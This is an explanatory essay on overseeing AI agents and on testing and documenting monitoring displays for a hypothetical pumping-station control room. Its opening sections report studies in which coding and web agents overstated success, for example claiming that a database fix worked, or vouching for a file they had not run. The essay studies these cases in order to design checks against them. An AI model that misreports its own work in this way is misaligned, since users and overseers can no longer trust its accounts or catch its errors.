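*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between software developers and their agents. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. Some unsupported claims may have been true, so the share of reports with a false claim could be lower.

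In one case, a user complained that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code discarded every instruction to the database because each one began with a comment. A reader who checked only that the agent had added the code would have accepted its report.

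Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that agents had taken back after a user objected. Overstated success accounted for 69% of them. Since a user had to notice each error, the sample probably overrepresents failures that are easy to notice, such as a repair that doesn't work. Dealing with a disputed claim took another 4.3 messages from the user on average and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time.

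Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build other agents, found nine final reports that the record contradicted, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, but with so few of these reports, their true error rate could still be as high as 13%. In one of the false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program's results in two test cases, although the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

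False claims of success are uncommon in some settings. In one experiment in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), premature claims of completion ended only 1.6% of runs. The paper also cites an audit by Advani, in which false success was about a tenth as common in the one domain where an independent simulator could verify the result. The domains may have differed in other ways, but the audit supports checking the state of the system rather than the agent's account of it.

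### Three studies of people checking a web agent

An agent's trace, the record of its steps as shown to the user, should let people catch such errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested whether it does. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Magentic-UI shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

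In the first study, people ran three tasks at once. One was to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart. One participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries, and according to the log, the agent had added three items. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two items. The error was visible in the cart, but reading the log more carefully would not have revealed it.

The other tasks went worse. When asked to compare annual passes with daily tickets for an aquarium, people working with the agent got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six of these, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several checked it only if the final answer seemed wrong.

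The second study tested three shorter ways of presenting a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A text with citations linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer, whether each was met, and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
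|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

(The counts follow from the published percentages.)

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. That may be why the flowchart did worst, since a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent carried out each step correctly. Participants liked the list of assumptions and used it to find errors. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which only the specification showed.

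This is weak evidence that the specification is better. Each design had its own three tasks, so the flowchart's may have been harder, and chance could plausibly produce a difference of six answers. The researchers made the summaries by hand, and the runs came from GPT-4o, an older model. They also decided, after collecting the answers but before analysing them, to count "insufficient information" as correct for some tasks.

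### What the final design changed

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot, and a green tick, yellow question mark or red cross marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants judged GPT-5's runs on eight tasks, four with this design and four with the ordinary trace. The tasks assigned to each design varied between participants, which made the comparison fairer than in the second study.

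The results are given as Hedges' *g*, which measures how far apart two averages are compared with how much individual results vary:

*g* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)/*s* × (1 − 3/(4*N* − 9))

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two averages, *s* is the standard deviation within the groups, and *N* is the number of results. The last factor corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. (For comparisons across all the tasks, the researchers used a version for paired results.)

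When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new design and 270.8 with the old. There were 26 such answers, with a standard deviation of about 61.7 seconds, which gives a *g* of −0.65 after a small-sample correction (−41.2/61.7 × 0.97). The time saved over all tasks was smaller (*g* = −0.29).

The new design helped people find errors faster, but it didn't help them find more. Accuracy barely changed (*g* = 0.18). People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new design and 35 of 48 with the old. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either design, and that the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers.

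The new design also made people more confident in their mistakes. Those who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old design (*g* = 0.85). The researchers suspect the green ticks were the reason. They had added the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the requirement got a tick.

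All these effects are uncertain because the study had so few participants. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the design could have reduced accuracy somewhat or improved it a lot. The interval for the time saved on correctly identified errors includes zero, and the one for misplaced confidence starts at 0.01. Participants could also use the browser to do the tasks themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the designs. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday work.

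### How developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, nearly all of whom used software agents at least several times a week. They did much of their oversight before the agent produced anything, by setting limits and giving it standing instructions, then working out a plan with it. They also watched it run and reviewed the result. Because reviewing large amounts of generated code is hard, they took shortcuts, such as treating code as correct if it passed its tests.

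That shortcut saves time, but it can miss false claims of success. Yang and colleagues found such claims in reports where the edits were real and the tests had passed, because the tests did not cover what the report claimed. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the developers' goal as efficient rather than perfect oversight, which seems reasonable for people with other work to do. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked for the same company as the researchers, and interviews can't show how often the shortcuts let an error through.

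Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce more text than anyone can follow and ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention. People who no longer do the work also lose the skill they need to judge it, as Bainbridge warned about process operators. Poor oversight can then lead to worse oversight, because developers train models partly on people's feedback.

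The first half of this argument fits the studies above. The claim about lost skill is plausible, but the evidence for it in AI agents is early, and Mitchell and colleagues' position paper has no experiment of its own. The developers' planning and standing instructions also suggest that people can oversee the work at an earlier stage instead of giving up oversight. Still, Mitchell and colleagues make the useful point that people are more likely to agree with a machine's judgement if they see it before forming their own, so an engineer who checks a report should look at the records first. They also cite research in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

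### The case for summaries and agent-built dashboards

A written report is still useful to the control room, since nobody is going to read a million figures. In the first web-agent study, people returning to a task found summaries useful for catching up. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reviews the case for using language models to write summaries. In several studies, readers preferred the models' summaries to human ones, and the models' summaries contained fewer invented facts. Some of the favourable evidence comes from tests judged by language models, which can prefer their own output. A summary with no invented facts can also draw overly broad conclusions and omit exceptions.

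A language model can also build the display. Lee, Kuo and Ma (2026), in *Agentic Dashboards*, propose that designers write down the goals, data, limits and checks for an analysis, and let an agent choose the methods and graphs while the user asks questions. In their example, an expert asks how a city's air quality differed in July. The agent draws a daily trend, a map of monitoring stations and a chart by wind direction. When the expert selects the stations along a highway, the agent adds a comparison of pollutants and suggests removing the wind chart. Each graph comes with a record of the data and assumptions behind it.

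This would suit a control room engineer who wants to know why pressure dipped at the hill stations last Tuesday, since no designer would have built a screen for that question. It wouldn't suit the main display. Lee and colleagues recommend predesigned systems for recurring work that has to be reliable, because designers can test these in advance and users learn where to look. They also warn that an agent may choose the wrong method or change the screen without the user noticing, and that a graph can be wrong even if users can trace how it was made. They illustrate the approach with an example but didn't test it with users, so whether people would catch those errors is unknown.

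### Checking the nightly report

The control room can keep its written report if software checks it against the records before anyone reads it. The draft about the 200 stations would go through five steps.

1. **Check the claims by program.** Have the model attach a query to each sentence, naming the stations, the measurement, the limit and the period. For "All 200 stations held pressure", the query asks which stations stayed at or above 3.5 bar from 22:00 to 06:00. The program finds 194 that did, none that dropped below the limit, and six with gaps. For the pump at Station 57, it finds a motor current of zero after the supposed restart.

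The designer should write the queries for common words in advance. Otherwise the model might check the word "restarted" by searching for a restart command, which was in the log.

2. **List assumptions and things not found.** The report assumes that 3.5 bar counts as holding pressure. It should also state that the readings from six stations are incomplete. "Not found" has to stay separate from "contradicted", just as a grey tile has to stay separate from a red one.

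3. **Reconcile the counts.** This step starts from the log, so it can find omissions. Suppose the log holds 23 events: six lost links, the stopped pump, its failed restart, the rising current at Station 88, nine brief limit crossings and five maintenance jobs. The draft accounts for one of them. The program should match events by their identification numbers as well as their total, since a report of five alarms may describe a different five from those in the log.

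Station 88 is in the log only because a rule flags any motor that is less than ten days from its safety limit. This check will miss any exception that no rule detects.

4. **Link each claim to its record.** Clicking the sentence about Station 57 should open the graph of its motor current, not the model's explanation. The program should confirm that each link leads to the right station and the right hours, because readers may take the link itself as proof.

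5. **Sample full traces at random.** An engineer picks a report by lot, reads the station records and writes down what the report should contain. Only then do they read the report and the trace of how the model produced it. Picking only reports that look odd would miss the fluent ones with something left out.

After the first four steps, the report might read:

> Pressure stayed at or above 3.5 bar all night at 194 of 200 stations. Stations 9, 41, 63, 101, 144 and 190 have gaps in their data, so their pressure is unknown for part of the night. At station 57, the main pump stopped at 02:14 and did not restart. The standby pump is running, so the station has no backup. At station 88, the motor current is 75 amps, up 15 in a week. At this rate the safety switch will stop the motor in about seven days. There were also 9 brief limit crossings and 5 maintenance jobs.

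Some useful sentences, such as a guess at why the pump stopped, can't be turned into a query, but a second language model can check them against the records. Yang and colleagues built such a checker with GPT-6 Astra and tested it on 419 reports. It scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was just asked to find unfaithful claims, so it helps to tell the checker which kinds of error to look for. But the same team defined the errors and labelled the test reports, and the checker may do less well on pumps than on code.

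When a sentence in a summary fails a check, the system should put a warning beside it and still deliver the report. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, a rule that stopped an agent whenever a required progress marker was missing ended 23% of runs, most of them before the work was done. A morning crew would be worse off with no report than with one that had "not confirmed" beside one line.

The random sample measures how often serious faults get past the other checks. It is too small to protect the crew on any particular night. If an engineer examines every report for the first 60 nights and finds no serious fault, the true rate is probably below 5%. After that, one report a week is enough to notice a large change. If a fifth of the reports became faulty, the engineer would find the first bad one after about five weeks on average. A new version of the model may leave out different things, so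 the 60 nights should start again whenever the company installs one.

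## Testing whether people find the exceptions

A designer who has chosen the groups, limits, alarms and graphs still doesn't know whether operators will notice a failing station. The designer can find out by putting known faults on the display and counting how many the operators report. Asking operators whether they like the new screen is easier, but it doesn't show whether they notice faults.

### Why opinions are a poor test

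Operators can't report a fault they never noticed. Someone who watches a green panel for a week while the pump at Station 88 wears out will probably call the display clear and the week quiet. Leaving information out makes a display easier to read, so operators may even rate it higher because of what it omits. Useful displays can also be unpopular. Drivers found Kunze's heartbeat display tiring, but they reacted better with it.

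Asking people how aware they were is also a poor test of whether they noticed the exceptions. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 earlier reviews, which covered at least 477 studies. The most common questionnaire asks people to rate their own awareness after a task. In most studies, these ratings had no significant correlation with people's answers to factual questions about the situation. But the ratings rose with confidence and workload, and people who had done well by luck may have rated themselves too highly.

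Confidence is a poor measure of whether people found the exceptions, for the same reason. In the web-agent study, the new design made people more confident in their mistakes. Users' opinions are still useful for finding confusing labels or predicting whether operators will keep a screen open.

### What to count

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Exceptions found | Share of planted faults reported while there is still time to act |
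| False reports | Faults reported per shift that were not there |
| Time to detection | Time from the first visible sign to the report |
| Correct diagnosis | Share of reports that name the right station and a suitable action |
| Confidence when wrong | Average stated confidence among people who gave a wrong answer |

The number of faults found means little without the number of false reports, because an operator who reports everything will miss nothing. Signal detection theory combines the two. Let *H* be the share of periods with a fault in which the operator reports one, and *F* the share of fault-free periods in which the operator also reports one. Then

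*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher *d′* means that the operator is better at telling faults from normal operation. A higher *c* means that the operator is more reluctant to report one.

Suppose operators with display A find 80% of faults and make false reports in 20% of quiet periods, while those with display B find 60% and make false reports in 5%. Operators with B are better at telling faults from quiet periods (*d′* is 1.9, compared with 1.7 for A), even though they find fewer faults. If they became as willing to report as those using A, they would find about 85% of the faults. The designer should therefore choose B and encourage operators to report more readily.

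Average detection times can mislead too, because a missed fault has no detection time. A display that reveals only the five easiest of ten faults may have a shorter average than one that reveals all ten. Measuring the share of faults found before a deadline avoids this problem.

When someone misses a fault, the designer needs to know why. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list three conditions for successful monitoring: the information must be available, the person must notice it, and the person must interpret it correctly. A designer can test the first condition without operators, by replaying old incidents and injecting new faults to see whether they appear on the dashboard. It makes sense to start there, because operators can't notice a fault that the dashboard doesn't show.

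### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, the designer feeds the recorded measurements from a past incident into the new display and notes when the first sign appears. The designer then compares that time with the last moment at which a response would have helped. For the control room, the results might be:

| Recorded incident | First visible on the main view | First alarm | Last useful response |
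|---|---|---|---|
| Pump wears out at Station 88 | Day 2 | Day 9 | Day 13 |
| Tank leaks 30 cubic metres an hour | 1 hour | None | 10 hours |
| Pressure drops for three minutes each night | Never | None | Day 5 |

The display passes on the pump and the leak. It fails on the pressure drops, perhaps because it draws hourly averages.

The first small wobble in a graph looks like a warning to anyone who knows how the incident ended, a problem Hochstein also complains of in accident investigators. To avoid this bias, the designer can mix recordings of incidents with recordings of ordinary days and give them to two people who don't know which days had incidents. They mark the moment when they would have looked more closely at a station. If they mark ordinary days as often as incidents, the warning sign wasn't really visible.

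The designer should also set aside some incidents to use only in the test. A rule written to catch last year's leak will catch it in a replay, but that doesn't show it would catch the next one. The recordings need their original detail, since nobody can replay a three-minute drop from hourly averages. A replay also can't respond to the operator. If the operator starts a standby pump, the recorded pressure will keep falling as it did on the day, so the test is useful only until the operator's first action.

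### Injecting faults

Replays cover only events that have already happened and been recorded. To test other faults, the designer can create them on purpose. Cory Minton of Splunk told IT Brew that a dashboard that doesn't turn red in a staged scenario won't work in real operation either. Splunk sells monitoring software and so benefits from this advice, but it is sound. A failed test proves that the display has a gap, although a successful one covers only the fault that was staged.

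The control room should inject at least three kinds of fault:

- **A dead sensor.** The sensor might send nothing, repeat its last value, or send a value with a mark saying it is invalid. The designer should try all three, because the maker of the Royal Majesty's autopilot had prepared only for blank fields. Each time, the tile should turn grey once the last real reading passes its age limit.
- **A failure in one small group.** The designer could stop the eight stations on one power line, then a few pumps that share a software version. At least one test should use a group that the screen doesn't already show, since the designer has probably thought hardest about the groups on the screen.
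- **A fault in the monitoring itself.** The designer freezes the alarm software and then stops a pump, the order in which things failed in Ohio in 2003. The screen should announce that the alarms aren't working, and the stopped pump should still be visible on the main view.

The false readings should enter the system where the station's real data does, so that they pass through every step on the way to the screen. They must not reach the pump controllers, because a controller that receives a false low pressure will speed up a pump that is working normally. The safest method is to send a copy of the live data to a second display and alter only the copy.

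### Pausing the task to ask questions

Once a fault is visible, the designer can test whether operators notice and understand it. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) does this in a simulator. The simulation stops at random moments, the screens go blank, and the operator answers questions about the state of the system. The researcher then compares the answers with the simulation's actual state at that moment.

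The questions cover all three levels of situation awareness. For the worn pump, they might be:

1. Which stations have become less efficient this week?
2. Why is Station 88 drawing more current?
3. Which station will stop first if nobody acts?

Each question should have a clear right answer and concern something the operator has to know for the job. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* adds that SAGAT is better at detecting differences when the questions come at random times than when they all come at the end. Operators should also get questions about healthy stations, because if every question is about Station 88, they will soon start watching it.

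The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) asks questions one at a time while the task continues and the screens stay on. The researcher records whether each answer is right and how quickly the person gives it. The method is usable in a working control room because a colleague could ask the questions by telephone, such as which hill stations have no backup pump. Because the answer may be on the screen, SPAM partly measures how fast people can find information. People may also put off answering until they are less busy, so the scores may leave out the moments when awareness was worst.

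In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) analysed 243 studies of these methods. SAGAT detected an expected difference, for example between two displays, in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended, compared with 64% of studies for SPAM. Across all 152 SAGAT studies, the figure was 85.5%, according to Moens and colleagues. Some of the expected differences may not have existed, in which case a good test would not have found them.

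### Whether pausing changes the result

Critics say that SAGAT interrupts people's thinking by stopping the simulation, and may change the awareness it is supposed to measure. Moens and colleagues found that reviews disagree. One cites a construction study in which SPAM was less intrusive than SAGAT. Another found that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload in 6 of 15 studies, while none of 11 studies found such harm from SAGAT.

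Most of the evidence favours pausing, but it isn't independent of SAGAT's inventor. Endsley's meta-analysis reports the same 40% rate of problems with SPAM. Eleven studies found no harm, but that result is compatible with harm in up to 24% of such studies, and small studies can easily miss a small effect. A company can settle the question for its own control room by running half of the sessions without pauses and comparing how many faults people find. Pumping stations change slowly, so a two-minute pause probably matters less there than in a cockpit.

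### Whether awareness scores predict performance

Endsley found that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance equally well. The average correlation in her analysis was about 0.46. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, showed that this number is too high. (They were responding to the online version of her paper from 2019.)

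Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or close to it. She reasoned, correctly, that not every aspect of awareness matters for every measure of performance, but she used the results themselves to choose which ones mattered. The typical study had 24 participants, and at that size a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to come close to significance. The average of the selected correlations was therefore bound to be substantial. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers, the average fell to 0.29.

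Endsley also gave a paper full marks for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations was significant. A paper that tests three independent correlations has about a 14% chance of full marks even if awareness is unrelated to performance.

A correlation of 0.46 would mean that awareness scores account for about 21% of the variation in performance, while at 0.29 they account for about 8%. A later meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), also found a moderate positive association. Still, a good SAGAT score can't replace a count of missed faults. SAGAT is more useful for explaining why operators missed a fault. If they knew that the current was rising but not that the pump was worn, a larger graph won't help, but a label or training might.

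### How many trials a low miss rate needs

If operators miss a share *m* of faults, the chance that they miss none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *m* gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

With 30 trials and no misses, this upper bound is about 10%. A perfect score in 30 trials therefore can't rule out that operators miss nearly one fault in ten. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 trials. A single miss makes the requirement much larger:

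| Upper bound on the miss rate | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

These numbers hold only if the trials are independent. Ten operators who each do 30 trials produce 300 results, but a careful operator will tend to do well on all 30. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the 300 trials are equivalent to only about 77 independent ones (300 / (1 + 29 × 0.1)), and the bound rises from 1% to about 4%. Adding operators is better than giving the same ones more trials.

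The bound also applies only to the mix of faults in the test. If the 30 trials contain five faults of each of six kinds, a perfect score still leaves an upper bound of 45% on the miss rate for any one kind.

### Why people who expect faults find more of them

To get 300 trials quickly, a designer might show operators a fault every few minutes. The operators would probably do much better in this test than on an ordinary night, when serious faults are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people searching images do badly when the target seldom appears. In an artificial baggage-screening task, misses rose four-fold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016). Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained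 airport checkpoint screeners* that professionals are affected too.

When targets are rare, people become more reluctant to say that one is there, but they don't seem to get worse at seeing them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, *c*, a measure of reluctance to report a target, rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while *d′*, a measure of the ability to detect one, did not change consistently. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

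A shift in *c* can make a test very misleading. If *d′* is 1.9 and *c* is 0 in a test with frequent faults, operators find 83% of the faults. If *c* rises to 1 in the real control room, the same operators with the same display find only 48%.

The effect may be smaller in control rooms than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, since this kept reminding them how rare the targets were, and operators seldom get such feedback. Searching a picture for a few seconds also differs from watching pumps all night. But older experiments in which people waited for an occasional signal, a task much closer to an operator's, found the same change in *c*.

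### Adding rare, unannounced tests

Weapons and bombs are rare in real baggage, so airports test screeners with false ones. Threat Image Projection, which many countries require, adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, a message immediately appears saying that it was a test. Screeners with poor monthly results have to take more training.

Such tests may also help people find real targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a rare T or O among similar letters. In one experiment with 81 students, the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a target, which was the same letter 80% of the time. Detection of that letter on ordinary trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance.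 In another experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked more at shapes resembling the more frequent target in the extra trials, which may explain the improvement.

Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result. They added images with simulated tumours, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, and told people they were doing so. In their more realistic experiment, people found more tumours than under the usual system of two readers per image, but they also raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell images with tumours from those without was about the same. Becker's students made almost no false reports in any condition, perhaps because a T is easy to recognise up close, so a similar trade-off is still possible on harder tasks.

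For the control room, that trade-off is probably worth making, because checking a false report takes a few minutes of looking at graphs. The tests should include many kinds of fault, since practice at finding dead sensors may do little to help operators find leaks. Operators should know that tests happen but not when. They should treat every fault as real until the screen identifies it as a test. The screen should do this as soon as they respond, before anyone sends a crew. The software should cancel tests during a real incident and never hide a station's real alarm behind a false reading.

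### A test plan for the pumping-station display

The company should write down its pass marks before the first test, or it will be tempted to excuse whatever goes wrong. A plan for the invented control room could have four stages:

| Stage | Test | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 20 past incidents that the designers have not used | A serious incident stays invisible until it is too late to act |
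| Injection | Dead sensors, small-group failures and monitoring faults, each in several forms | The display shows a failed part as healthy |
| Simulator | 30 operators work three four-hour shifts each, with one serious fault in one of the shifts | Any operator misses the fault, fewer than 24 diagnose it correctly, or false reports average more than one per shift |
| Live trial | The old display stays available, and each operator gets one unannounced test a week | Any operator misses a serious fault |

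The company can borrow operators from neighbouring water companies for the simulator stage. Because each operator faces only one serious fault, the 30 trials are close to independent. The two quiet shifts make operators less likely to expect a fault and let the company count false reports. Operators should answer the SAGAT questions in a separate session, so that the pauses can't affect whether they find the fault.

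There is no pass mark for how confident operators are in wrong diagnoses, because there may be only a few such diagnoses. If the operators who were wrong were as confident as those who were right, the designer should find out what on the screen convinced them.

If a perfect score is required, a display with a true miss rate of 2% would fail the simulator stage about 45% of the time. Allowing one miss in 46 trials gives the same 10% bound and lets that display pass 77% of the time, but it takes 16 more operators. The company has to choose between these plans before testing begins, because if it plans for 30 trials and adds 16 only after somebody misses a fault, a display with a 10% miss rate has a 7% chance of passing instead of 4%.

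If a fault is missed at any stage, the company should fix the problem and test again with different faults, because operators talk to one another and will know the old ones. The live trial continues after the full release because only tests on ordinary nights can measure how many faults operators miss when they aren't expecting any. Whenever the company changes a limit, a grouping or the model that writes the nightly report, it should rerun the replays and injected faults. These tests need no operators, so software can repeat them overnight.

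## Stating in writing what the display leaves out

The company running the hypothetical control room now knows that its main view never shows a three-minute pressure drop and that its operators found all 30 serious faults in the simulator. A manager or resident who sees only a green panel knows neither fact. The company can report both facts to them in a disclosure record, a short document that states what the display leaves out and how well it performed in tests.

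### The record for the pumping-station display

The record needs eight entries. (All the details here are invented.)

| Entry | Pumping-station display, 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coverage | 200 stations with 12 measurements each, of which two stations are not reporting. The display does not cover water quality or the pipes between stations, and the main view does not show brief pressure drops. |
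| Grouping | By power line (25 groups), district (20) and pump model (4), but not by software version. |
| Age of data | New readings arrive every minute. A tile turns grey when its pressure reading is over three minutes old or its motor current reading is over two hours old. |
| Status rules | A station turns amber when its motor is less than ten days from the 90-amp safety limit, and red at 85 amps. The panel turns red at five faulty stations. |
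| Silenced alarms | Four are silent now, the longest for six hours. Every silence ends within eight hours. |
| Misses and false alarms | The software misses about one fault in 20, and about half of its 19 alarms a day are false. Operators missed none of 30 simulated faults, so their true miss rate could be as high as 10%. |
| Calibration | Of 50 pumps with a stated 80% chance of needing a repair, 30 needed one. The screen now shows 60% for such pumps, but nobody has checked this on new forecasts. |
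| Last test | 14 September 2026, with 30 operators working three four-hour shifts each and no storms. On 2 October the company replaced the model that writes the nightly report, and it has not repeated the tests. |

Software should fill in the number of stations reporting and the list of silenced alarms, because these change by the minute. A named engineer should sign the rest. Where the company hasn't measured something, the entry should read "not known".

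Some entries make sense only when read with others. For example, the 30 faults found are evidence about the display as it was on 14 September, and according to the last entry, part of that display has since changed.

### Versions for different readers

An operator has no time to read eight entries during a fault, so the main screen should show the ones that affect the next decision, such as "2 stations unknown, 4 alarms silent". When a customer complains of low pressure, the screen should also state that it doesn't show brief pressure drops.

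A manager decides what to fix and when to test again, so the manager's version should show how the miss and false-alarm rates have changed since the last test, and put the untested nightly report at the top. A regulator needs the full record, including the raw counts, the definition of a fault, the list of design changes and access to the recordings, so that its staff can recalculate the figures.

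Residents mostly want to know whether they can rely on their water supply and what to do if it fails. Their version might read:

> On 3 October, about 400 homes in Hillside had low water pressure for 50 minutes. Our monitoring did not detect this, and we learned of it from a customer. If your pressure drops, please call us even if our website shows normal service.

The public version can leave out which stations have no backup, since that information would help an attacker, but the regulator's version should include it. All four versions should draw on the same stored counts, so that the public and the regulator receive the same numbers for any given event.

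### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in supplying water. The Act's introductory text gives water pressure monitoring as an example of such a component. In Europe, an AI model that closes some of the control room's alarms could therefore count as high-risk. The averages and fixed colour limits would not, because the Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people.

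Four articles matter most for a display:

- **Article 13** makes the supplier provide instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and, where applicable, how to interpret the output.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets the people in charge understand the system's limits, notice anomalies and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.
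- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and makes the supplier declare that level and the measures used in the instructions.
- **Article 26** makes the organisation using the system follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. An employer must also tell workers before using it at their workplace.

Article 15 doesn't specify which measure of accuracy to declare. The supplier of the alarm model could declare that 99.9% of the alarms the model closes are false, and leave out the real faults it hides. Technical standards under the Act may close this gap. Article 14 sets no limit on how many faults operators may miss. Neither article requires a water company to tell its customers about the limits of its monitoring.

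None of these duties applies yet. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act suits AI agents poorly because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. For the nightly report, this is a fair criticism of Article 13, since instructions written in January can't list what a language model will omit in June. Monitoring under Article 26 could catch some of these omissions if the company samples reports at random. But the monitoring duty applies only to high-risk systems, and software that writes a shift report may not qualify.

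### Medical, aviation and nuclear rules

Under US law, software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions, including that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, recommends explaining the software's inputs, logic and test results, and pointing out missing or corrupted data. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses signals, so an alarm based on a heart trace is still regulated as a device.

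In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts also published principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. They recommend telling users about performance, known failure modes and gaps in the data, and adapting the information to each audience, including patients. Both documents are non-binding guidance.

The US rule on alerts in large aeroplanes, 14 CFR 25.1322, is binding, although older designs can follow earlier versions. It reserves red for warnings and amber or yellow for cautions, and requires a design that minimises false and nuisance alerts. If the crew suppresses an alert because the alerting system is faulty, the flight deck must display a clear and unmistakable notice that it is suppressed. The rule is stricter than the others on silenced alarms, but it doesn't require anyone to tell pilots how often an alert is false.

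Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use the guidelines in NUREG-0700, last revised in 2020, to review control-room designs. The guidelines recommend that the display change visibly when an instrument fails, and that operators be able to call up suppressed alarms and see which input set off a shared alarm. A plant's owner can propose another approach. A companion document, NUREG-0711, covers testing with operators.

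| Entry | EU AI Act (Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26) | FDA documents | US crew-alert rule | NUREG-0700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Required in general terms | Recommended | Omitted | Recommended |
| Grouping | Only for groups of people | Only for groups of patients | Omitted | Recommended for shared alarms |
| Age of data | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Recommended for failed readings |
| Status rules | Required where applicable | Recommended | Colours fixed by law | Recommended |
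| Silenced alarms | Omitted | Omitted | Required | Recommended |
| Misses and false alarms | Accuracy required, measure left open | Performance recommended | No rates required | No rates recommended |
| Calibration | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Last test | Tested accuracy, but no date | Test results recommended | Omitted | Omitted |
| In effect today | No | Yes, as advice | Yes, as law | Yes, as review guidance |

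("Omitted" means that the text doesn't name the item. A more general duty may still cover it.)

The failure to mention calibration is a serious gap because more displays now show probabilities from AI models. A supplier could meet every specific item in the table and still show "80%" for events that happen 60% of the time.

### Reporting failed emergency calls in Australia

Australian phone companies already had to report outages when the Optus network blocked emergency calls in September 2025. The regulator, ACMA, had formally warned TPG Telecom for being slow to tell Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls, about an 80-minute outage the year before (Critical Comms' *TPG receives warning following Triple Zero compliance failure* (2025)). But companies had to report an outage only once they knew about it, so a display that hides an outage also delays the report. In the Optus case, ACMA's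 chair said, "we weren't notified of the outage at all until the outage was resolved" (iTnews' *Optus accused of low-effort, "inaccurate" outage notifications*).

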